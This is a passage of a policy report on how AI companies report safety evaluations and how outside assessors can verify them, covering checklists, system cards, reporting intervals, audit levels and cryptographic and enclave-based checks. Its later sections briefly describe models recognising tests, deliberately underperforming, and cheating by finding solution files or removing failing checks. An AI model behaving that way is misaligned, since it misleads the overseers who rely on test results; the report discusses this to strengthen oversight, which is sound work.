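A published score can mislead if it leaves out how many questions the model refused to answer. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 of the other 60 right, it scores 20% overall but 33% on the questions it attempted. Someone who got past its refusals with a jailbreak might get much more help than the overall score suggests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) argued in a letter to NIST that products add safeguards to the underlying model, so the two often behave differently and need different tests.

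California's SB 53 requires less than this list. The largest developers must report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A company could report all of this without explaining how it ran any of its tests.

### A checklist for biological and chemical tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a more demanding standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, how the testers elicited the model's best performance, how the model performed, how it compared with humans, and how the results were interpreted. A report earns one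 point, half a point or nothing for each criterion that applies.

Under STREAM, a company can leave out a sensitive detail and still earn the point if it shows the detail to an independent party, which then confirms in the report that it saw it. Information outside the report doesn't count, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one place. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

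*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three system cards from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed at the time. For the best-reported test in each card, OpenAI's o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 card 11 of 23, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card 5 of 19. None of the three included an example question or specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

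Some of the omissions changed what readers could conclude. Google compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one right answer. The test's designers recommend a harder version, in which the model must pick every right answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the newer model had improved.

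These gaps extend beyond biology. *Evaluation Cards*, a newer proposal for a common reporting format, includes a tool that checked 101,843 results from 5,816 models and found systematic gaps.

### Testing a 2026 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, covers the same virology test. The two products share one underlying model, and Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved users. The table compares Anthropic's account of the test with the seven items an outsider needs.

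| Item | What Anthropic reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A score at or above the experts' average is "notable" and supports the view that the model may be able to help with known weapons | Whether a lower score would have ruled that out |
| Model version | Several scores in this group of tests come from an earlier version without safeguards | Which version produced this score |
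| Test method | Multiple-choice questions with images, and the names of the organisations that wrote them | The number of questions, an example, and whether a question can have several right answers |
| Raw result | An average of 0.58, with a chart of the uncertainty; experts averaged 0.221 | The number of runs |
| Conditions | The updated test supports newer models' "thinking and effort settings" | The settings Anthropic used |
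| Known failures | The version without safeguards sometimes refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks | How often this happened on the virology test |
| Withheld information | Nothing | Whether Anthropic left anything out, and why |

Anthropic refers readers to its earlier system cards for a detailed description of the test, but such a reference wouldn't count under STREAM. It is also unclear which version of the model Anthropic tested. Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final version, but a few pages later it explains that several scores came from an earlier one.

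The missing answer format matters because the experts took the harder version of the test, with several right answers. Reed and colleagues found that Anthropic used that version for Claude Opus 4, and it may have done so again for Mythos 5.1. If it used the easier version, Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 isn't directly comparable with the experts' 0.221. But o3 lost only 15 points on the harder version, and a similar drop would leave Mythos 5.1 at 0.43, still well above the experts. If a model scored 0.30, the same omission could leave readers unable to tell whether it beat the experts.

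Anthropic was more open about a change it made to the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Because Anthropic published both sets of scores, readers can see that the change reversed the two models' order, and that differences of a few points between its models mean very little.

The card also shows that Anthropic can report a test thoroughly. In one test, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would work and then design better ones. Anthropic gives the time limit, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring method, and compares the model with 57 people who took the same test. It also says the sequences were unpublished, so the model couldn't have seen them in training.

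The gaps in the virology test matter little here because Anthropic took the cautious view, treating the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and added safeguards. Its more reassuring conclusion, that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, depends more on human judgement. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness. Two chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero.

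STREAM's first version doesn't fully cover such exercises, so the evidence that matters most to this decision has the weakest reporting standard. Anthropic lists the weaknesses that kept the model below the higher threshold, including a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement, but doesn't say how much the model would have to improve before the company changed its mind.

### Reporting when a model comes out

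A report published on release day reaches customers when they are deciding whether to use a model. But it comes too late to warn anyone about risks from the company's own use of the model before release, and if the company never releases the model, there is no report.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model, Model 2, that appears more powerful than Mythos and that the company doesn't plan to release. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A rule that required reports only at release would not have required Anthropic to disclose the model. Anthropic disclosed it in August in one of its Risk Reports, which cover all its models and are published on a separate schedule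 from model releases.

A company's staff may use a model for weeks before its release. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, according to notes by hugobowne, and published the system card in April. Before staff could use the model, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing whether it might damage internal systems. A company that does such a review could publish a short summary of the model's main test results and the safeguards in place when internal use begins.

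### Fixed dates, incidents and continuous checks

Reports due on fixed dates cover unreleased models, and, as with clinical trials, it is obvious when one is missing. A company that chooses its own dates can wait for better results. However, with fixed dates, news has to wait for the next report.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a safeguard failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic described it in its Risk Report of 14 August, about four months after it ended. A duty to report incidents could have made the failure public sooner, but only if it covered failed safeguards as well as harm. SB 53's reporting duty mostly depends on injuries or catastrophic harm, so it might not have applied.

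Incident reports also need enough background for readers to judge how common the problem is. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three security incidents, or about one in every 47,000 runs. Congressman Casar (2026) then wrote to the company again to ask which models, dates and types of test the review had covered, and whether there were any other incidents. Without the answers, readers can't tell whether the rate applies to all of Anthropic's testing or only to the part it searched.

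Continuous checks are best for anything that changes often and a computer can measure. For example, a program could send the same 1,000 harmful requests to a public model every night and publish how many the model refused. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting models and the software around them. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. If an audit found that a filter worked, the finding would lapse when the company replaced the filter.

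Checking a safety team's authority or a company's culture takes interviews and judgement, so Brundage and colleagues recommend deep periodic assessments of both. They would add reviews after releases and serious incidents, and continuous monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

### The intervals companies must meet now

| Source of the duty | What the company must produce | When | Main recipient |
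|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Report on a new frontier model | By release | Public |
| SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | State emergency services office |
| SB 53 | Review of the safety framework, with an update if needed | Every year | Public |
| SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State authorities |
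| EU Code | Model Report | Before the model goes on the European market | AI Office |
| EU Code | Updated Model Report | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | AI Office |
| EU Code | Report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report on all its models | Every three to six months | Public, with redactions |

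Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* is the source for the incident deadlines in SB 53, and GovAI's account of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the source for the interval between the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic can change that interval itself, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

SB 53 covers internal use more often than the other two, but the public doesn't see the resulting summaries. CalMatters explains that both the summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the emergency services office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but a California Legislature analysis describes its information as anonymised and combined, so a reader might learn that companies reported six incidents but not which companies reported them.

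### How quickly a report goes out of date

One way to measure AI progress is by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted as the time they would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, it grows over *m* months by a factor of:

2^(*m*/4)

If a model can handle a four-hour task when one annual report is published, it could handle a 32-hour task by the next. With quarterly reports, that figure would rise to just under seven hours by the next report.

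Companies also need time to write the reports. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, so its information was a month old when it came out. If every report has a similar delay, the latest public information will be as old as the reporting interval plus a month just before the next report appears. The last column of the table includes that extra month.

| Time between reports | Growth between reports | Growth since the latest published information, just before the next report |
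|---|---|---|
| One year | 8-fold | 9.5-fold |
| Six months | 2.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Three months | 1.7-fold | 2-fold |
| One month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |

Moving from annual to quarterly reports provides most of the benefit. Going from quarterly to monthly would triple the number of reports for a much smaller additional gain.

These figures measure capability, not risk. A model that can do eight times as much isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous, because the company may have improved its safeguards or limited who can use it. Risk can also rise while capability stays the same, as it may have when Anthropic's filters weren't running on contractors' chats. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. A quarterly report should therefore cover changes in safeguards, access and known failures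 as well as new test scores.

### What more reporting would cost

The most serious drawback of publishing is that a report could help an attacker. A company can reduce this risk by describing a dangerous test without giving away the answer. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but leave in the question's structure, the approximate length of the hidden passages and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test. These details let an expert judge how demanding the test is without telling an attacker much.

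Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the hidden information may be the evidence for a company's claim. Anthropic states that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research, but it removed many of the measurements behind that claim from the public version of its August report. The measurements could help competitors, so the company has a legitimate reason to keep them private, but the public can't check the claim without them.

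A company can repeat its best tests only as often as staff time allows. For one exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with AI specialists, gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and had independent experts grade the results. Repeating this exercise every month would be expensive and would probably add little. Anthropic already leaves out some of its most demanding studies when a new model doesn't advance the frontier. More frequent reports could rely mainly on automated tests, and companies could run human studies once or twice a year and after a large jump in a model's abilities.

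Writing the reports takes less time than running the tests. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and found that companies could meet many of the criteria in a few sentences. Companies already know how many questions they asked and which version of the model they tested.

Frequent reports can also become routine, as risk sections in company accounts have. Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long, and few people will reread that much every quarter to find what changed. A quarterly report could open with a one-page list of every new model, changed safeguard, added or dropped test, and revised conclusion. If nothing had changed, the company could say so in one sentence and would be responsible for its accuracy.

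Companies also need to be able to drop tests that are no longer informative. Anthropic no longer runs some automated tests of AI research ability because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. It also plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past DNA manufacturers' screening, because it doubts that the results predict real danger. It announced this in advance and still published the latest results. A reporting standard could require the same notice, with one final report covering the old test and its replacement side by side.

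### Separate versions for the public, the assessor and the regulator

Companies can publish more often without giving away secrets if they write a full report and adapt it for different readers. A company might find, for example, that a certain prompt gets past its model's safeguards in 12 of 400 attempts and produces useful instructions for making a toxin.

The public version would give the 12 successes in 400 attempts, the model version, the safeguards that were on, and the date the company fixed the problem. An assessor would also get the prompt and the model's answers, to check the count and retry the attack after the fix. The regulator would get the assessor's findings and enough detail to decide whether other companies needed a warning, but wouldn't necessarily need every answer.

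Anthropic already does part of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on a version of the February Risk Report that included five passages removed from the public one. Anthropic also gave METR a private supplement with an internal review of the report, results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and details of a staff survey. METR could therefore tell the public whether the unpublished evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions.

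Regulators don't always get more information than assessors. The EU's AI Office receives the full Model Report, but California requires only a summary of a company's assessments of internal use. If the summary left out an important weakness, the state might not know to ask about it. A list of the documents it was based on would let officials request the ones they needed.

The main danger of separate versions is that a company could move everything embarrassing into the private ones. SB 53 lets companies redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

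In another risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had removed text that would help people misuse its models, or that would reveal business secrets without enough benefit to the public. It promised to ask everyone who reviewed the hidden text, inside and outside the company, whether the redactions were appropriate. Publishing the reviewers' answers, including any that disagreed with the company, would make this a stronger check. A useful answer would be specific: "We read all five hidden passages. Four describe the company's training methods. The fifth describes a failed test, and readers should be less confident in the report's conclusion because of it."

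## What can an outside assessor check, and what access does each check need?

Outside assessors can check most claims about a particular model if they get the right access, but confirming that nothing relevant is missing is much harder. For example, a reviewer who reads every passage a company removed from a report still can't tell whether the company left something out of the original. Researchers have developed ways to make records hard to alter and test results hard to fake, but they have mostly tried these methods on small models.

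### Five kinds of claim

Suppose a company makes five claims about a new model, each of which needs different evidence. The company says that the model scored 20% on a virology test and that staff ran the test before anyone used the model internally. It also says that a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons, that the safety committee considered the results before approving the release, and that the company has had no other safety incidents.

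| Claim | How to check it | Access needed | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Rerun the test | The same model version, the exact questions and the scoring rules | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Procedure | Compare dated records and interview staff | Test logs, release checklists, staff | Records that someone filled in afterwards |
| Safeguard | Try to defeat it | The model with its safeguards on, and a version with them off | Attacks the testers didn't think of |
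| Decision | Read the minutes and the evidence the committee had | Decision records, internal risk assessments | Discussions that nobody wrote down |
| Completeness | Sample records at random and account for computing power | All logs, hardware records, protected contact with staff | Anything the company never recorded |

Rerunning a test is the most direct of these checks, but it can be expensive. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), assessors usually rerun only results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Small changes in a prompt or setting can alter the score, and a model may answer the same question differently each time, so a slightly different score on a single rerun doesn't prove that the company made a mistake. A matching score shows that the company reported its result correctly, but an expert has to read the questions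 to find out whether the test measures the ability to make a virus or just general knowledge of microbiology.

To check whether a company followed a procedure, an assessor can compare records from different systems. Suppose the company says it tests a model before staff use it. If the test log dates the virology test to 10 March and the access records show staff using the model on 2 March, that claim is false. Interviews reveal whether staff normally follow the written procedure or complete the checklist a week later. Assessors who can't talk to employees, as seemed true of two of OpenAI's four, would find it hard to check this.

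To judge a safeguard such as a filter, assessors need access to the model both with and without it. They try to get past the filter, and they use the unfiltered model to find out what a successful attacker would gain. The company's list of known weaknesses also helps, because it saves them time rediscovering those weaknesses. One successful attack disproves a claim that nobody can get past the filter, but a week of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because other attackers may have more skill or patience.

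Minutes can show whether the committee saw a bad result before it approved the release. The assessor can then judge the committee's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum lists common errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or using favourable results and dismissing the rest. People who expect an audit may write their minutes for the auditor, so internal messages and interviews are useful too.

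### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in the findings. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Scope and access | Time and cost | What it can find | What it can't rule out |
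|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system; testing of several versions, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice; partial access to model internals; samples of logs; computing records; interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
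| AAL-3, high | The whole company; full access to models and training data; the right to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company and its hardware; tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

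The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the lower two levels, an auditor mainly looks for mistakes and assumes the company isn't lying. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and some other professions wouldn't call the result an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests. An AAL-2 auditor could well notice that a company forgot to run a required test, but would probably need AAL-3 access to discover that it had trained a second model in secret and told staff not to mention it.

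Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest that this group could include, for example, any company that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make both possible in 2027.

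For a company of Anthropic's size, staff time and sharing secrets with outsiders are likely to be bigger obstacles to AAL-2 than money.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still misjudge the company's risks. An auditor who examined only Anthropic's public products would have missed Model 2, which the company kept for internal use. An audit of a public product can also overlook a poorly guarded server that holds the model's weights. A model that behaves safely in a chat window may behave unsafely once a developer gives it tools and lets it work alone for hours.

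The levels describe how closely an auditor looked, which doesn't guarantee good judgement. Nobody yet knows whether two auditors at the same level would reach the same conclusion about the same company. Brundage and colleagues suggest testing this by giving different auditors the same evidence.

### The Forum's narrower account

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, gives outside assessors a smaller role, always complementing the company's internal process rather than replacing it. It sees three uses for them: confirming the company's own work, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff the company lacks. Confirmation may be enough for a model far below any danger threshold, while a model close to one may also need tests the assessor designs.

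The third use isn't really a check on the company. A biologist who designs a test for the company may greatly improve its safety work, but someone else should judge whether the test is any good.

The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and would protect training data and model weights in particular. Limits are reasonable because every extra person with access could leak something. But the company usually decides what is necessary, and assessors can't request a document they don't know exists. At AAL-3, by contrast, an auditor may look at anything. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

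### The governments' guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued its first guidance for outside assessors in 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers existing tests that a computer can grade, because new assessors will probably start with these.

Much of the advice is about preventing assessors from misleading themselves. They should write down what they want to measure before they begin, then divide the questions into three groups: a handful for exploring how the model responds, 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Assessors need to adjust their prompts because a badly worded question can make a capable model look weak. But if they keep adjusting until the model does well on the final questions, the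 score will partly reflect those adjustments. The guidance also tells them to keep complete logs and record the exact model version.

The guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. It therefore helps mainly with the first of the five claims. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British institute's account of the Seoul meeting, says the members will next pay particular attention to agents.

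### How many records must an assessor read?

Neither set of guidance tells an assessor how to confirm that a company has disclosed every incident. One approach is to read a random sample of its test records. If a share *p* of the records contains an undisclosed incident, the chance that *n* random records contain none is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the assessor needs this to be no more than 5%, so:

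*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 1% of the records contain an incident, the assessor has to read 299 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% do, the assessor has to read 2,995. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the proportion of records that contain an incident. The total number of records hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so at a 1% rate, 299 are enough whether the company has 100,000 records or 100 million.

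These figures assume that the assessor recognises every incident. An assessor who notices only half of them would need 598 records in the first case. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system for checking AI services, gives a more extreme example. If 10% of a company's answers are dishonest and a check catches 1% of those, each check has a 0.1% chance of finding a dishonest answer, and the assessor needs about 3,000 checks.

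Random sampling is poor at finding very rare events. An assessor sampling at random would have had to read about 89,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs (63%) for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three security incidents. A better method is for a program to search every record and for the assessor to read those it flags, although the program may miss kinds of incident it wasn't set up to detect.

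This arithmetic fails if the company can edit the log. Suppose a company has 100,000 records, and 1,000 of them show an undisclosed incident. If it deletes those 1,000 before the assessor arrives, the assessor will find no undisclosed incident, whether they read 299 of the remaining records or all 99,000. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls such logs "self-certifying", because whoever produces them also controls the system that could change them.

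### Fixing the records in advance

A company can prove that it hasn't changed its records by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them before anyone chooses which ones to inspect. A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same code as the first. For test records, it could work like this:

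1. When a test run ends, the company's system calculates a fingerprint of the record. It mixes in a random number, so that outsiders can't work out what the record contains by trying likely texts.
2. At the end of the day, the system combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one code remains. The company publishes that code.
3. The assessor then picks records at random.
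4. The company hands over those records, along with the intermediate codes that link each one to the published code. With 100,000 records, that takes only 17 codes per record.
5. The assessor recalculates the published code. If it doesn't match, the record isn't the one the company had that day.

The second step must come before the third. If the company knew which records the assessor would pick, it could clean up those few before publishing the code. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking how a company trained a model, and *VeriLLM* (2025), which checks a model's answers, both make the random choice only after the company has committed itself. The basic method is older than today's AI. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

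Publishing a fingerprint doesn't stop a company from leaving out a run before the end of the day or recording it falsely. One remedy is to number each run and publish a fingerprint when it starts, before anyone knows the result. If run 4,512 has a start but no result, the assessor can ask why. This would work like a clinical trial register, as long as staff can't start a run outside the system.

The assessor can look for such runs by comparing the logs with the computing power the company used. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which can provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the records account for 96% of that. The other 2.9 million chip-hours are unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, that is enough time for about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of the European threshold for a model with systemic risk. The company therefore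 couldn't have trained a model above that threshold from scratch in that data centre during the month without leaving a larger gap in the records. But it could have modified an existing model or run many undisclosed tests.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more detailed check of training itself. The developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model and records which data it used next. The assessor then picks a stretch of training between two saved copies and repeats it, to see whether the first copy turns into the second.

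Some serious breaches leave almost no trace in computing records. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick or switch off a single safety feature. They therefore want to combine technical checks with rewards for whistleblowers who report what a company has hidden.

### Tests inside secure hardware

When an outsider tests a model, one side usually has to reveal something valuable. Either the company gives the assessor its model, which the assessor might leak, or the assessor gives the company the test questions, which the company could use to train its next model. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, avoids both disclosures. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

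*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) explains how to run a safety test this way. The chip first signs a statement that identifies the software inside the enclave. The company and the assessor check that this is the program they agreed on, then send in the model and the questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave runs the test, produces an overall score, and signs a statement linking the score to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. The signed statement goes into a public log. If the company later serves the model from an enclave, customers can confirm that it is the model that was tested.

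The method makes it very difficult to fake a score or to test one model and report the result for another, but it doesn't improve a bad test. Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack earlier enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which maker to trust. But then one faulty enclave would be enough to leak the model.

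### Spot checks on the model people use

Most companies don't serve their models from enclaves, so an assessor needs another way to confirm that customers get the model that passed the tests. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that attacking a model can expose safety problems but can't establish which version is answering.

An assessor who has a trusted copy of the model needs only to ask the copy and the provider's version the same questions. *DiFR* (2025) describes how to do this even though models choose their words partly at random. The assessor makes both versions use the same random choices, so their answers should be almost identical, and frequent differences suggest that the provider has changed something. In the paper's tests, 300 tokens (short pieces of text) of output were enough to distinguish almost perfectly between a normal model and one heavily compressed to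 save money.

Guo and colleagues propose a way to check a model that a company keeps secret. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model. The assessor then sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proof only after the answers have come back, so the company can't prepare for the check. The proof shows how closely the calculations behind an answer match those of the fingerprinted model, without revealing the model.

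The system's designers were thinking of dishonest billing and cheap substitutes. They assume that a company gains little from cheating occasionally, so a dishonest one will misbehave on at least 10% of requests. Safety failures needn't follow that pattern. For example, Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off for its contractors, and an assessor posing as an ordinary customer wouldn't have found this, however many requests they sent.

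### What researchers have demonstrated

| Method | Demonstration | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Test in an enclave, public model | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 500 prompts on each of three tests | The model had to be compressed to fit |
| Test in an enclave, company's own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with unpublished questions | A small model by Google's standards |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | A small study of companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B | The assessor needs the model |
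| Proof for random requests | A prototype that slowed the service by about 1% | Misses rare misbehaviour |

The Gemini test is the most important of these because both sides had real secrets to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two outside organisations took part, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the audit institute where Brundage works. They couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their questions or the answers. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, has an interest in presenting the pilot as a success, but the pilot still went well beyond an earlier trial with Anthropic and the British institute. That trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of public biology data.

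*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the whole process in that earlier trial took 28 minutes, of which computation took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest agreeing on the test and approving it, even though they were all on the same call. Two organisations with lawyers and real secrets to protect would probably need far longer.

The cost of using enclaves for a large model is less clear. The Llama prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as a normal server with an AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues thought suitable AI chips could reduce the overhead to about five times. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of roughly 20%, and Trask and colleagues cite one below 5%. These figures come from different set-ups, and none comes from a test on a frontier company's largest model, which has to run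 on many chips at once. Brundage and colleagues also say the method must become much more efficient before it is practical for frontier models. NIST is working with OpenMined on such tests and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

With zero-knowledge proofs, an assessor would not need to trust a hardware maker. They let a company prove mathematically that it ran a certain calculation without showing the model or the data. But *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that for large language models, producing the proof takes minutes per request and far more computing power than generating the answer.

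None of these demonstrations comes close to checking a whole company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers what governments would need to verify a treaty, which is the standard AAL-4 aims for. It concludes that, until researchers make substantial progress, countries could probably get around checks built into AI chips or attached to data centres. Some of the other methods it describes could provide a degree of assurance with relatively little preparation.

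### How well do tests predict behaviour?

Even if an assessor confirms that a company ran the right test on the right model and reported the score honestly, the model may behave differently once people use it. One reason is that people use a model far more often than an assessor can test it. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000. An assessor who tries 3,000 tasks has only a 3% chance of seeing it. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day.

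That calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, which they often don't. A multiple-choice biology test shows whether a model can recognise the right answer, but not whether it could guide a beginner through a failed experiment. Computer grading makes this worse because it encourages assessors to measure whatever is easy to score. Attackers also have more time than testers, so they may find the most dangerous way around a safeguard only after release.

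Models can also behave differently because they detect signs of a test, as Anthropic conceded in a draft of its share filing. Assessors can search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers are still working out how to measure this. In the worst case, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. An auditor with AAL-2 access can look for signs of this in the model's internal activity, but no method yet detects it reliably.

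Cheating can inflate scores. Models have looked up answers online, found solution files left in the test environment, and removed checks that their work had failed. Assessors can cut off internet access where the test doesn't need it and read the logs for suspicious successes. Otherwise, a high score might show only that the model is good at cheating, which may itself be worth reporting.

The European code requires companies to show that their test results hold up outside the test setting. The governments' guidance describes these problems but doesn't estimate how often they make a result misleading. Assessors could start to measure this by publishing predictions. Before a release, an assessor might predict from test results that fewer than one in 10,000 agent tasks will involve unauthorised access to another computer system. Three months later, the assessor would draw a random sample from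 the company's fingerprinted logs. If a sample of 30,000 tasks contained no such access, it would support the prediction reasonably well. If it contained 40 cases, readers would have reason to trust that test less for the next model.

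## What have assessors working inside AI companies been allowed to see, and what did they find?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on frontier AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports. The evaluators would check whether a company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess how well its models were aligned. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day. Outsiders had already completed two short assessments inside OpenAI. The agreements OpenAI announced in November give assessors more time and more records, but they still see much less than an employee can.

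### What "employee-like" could mean

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company had let outsiders test its models for years. For GPT-5, testers could use early versions of the model and see selected results from OpenAI's own tests. Some also got versions with fewer safeguards, or could read the model's reasoning text. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, outside reviewers commented on OpenAI's tests of how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organisations outside the big AI companies had the equipment and expertise to repeat those tests. OpenAI changed the tests in response to some of the reviewers' suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

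These arrangements mostly let outsiders test a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's sample contracts also made their own terms confidential, so testers couldn't freely tell the public what they hadn't been allowed to see.

An employee can follow a lead without knowing where it will go. Suppose a researcher reads in a chat channel that two colleagues are worried about a test. She can ask them why, open the test log that afternoon, and find that someone stopped the test early. An outsider limited to a list of approved documents might never learn that the log exists.

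But employees don't all see the same things. A salesperson may never open the training code, so a company could give an assessor very little access and still call it employee-like. METR suggested a better comparison in an October proposal quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ideally, assessors could use much the same code and infrastructure as an employee who works on similar questions, such as the code for training models and the software for running simulations. On this reading, an assessor who studies whether training rewards cheating should see what the company's researchers see when they study that question, but doesn't need customer contracts.

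### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

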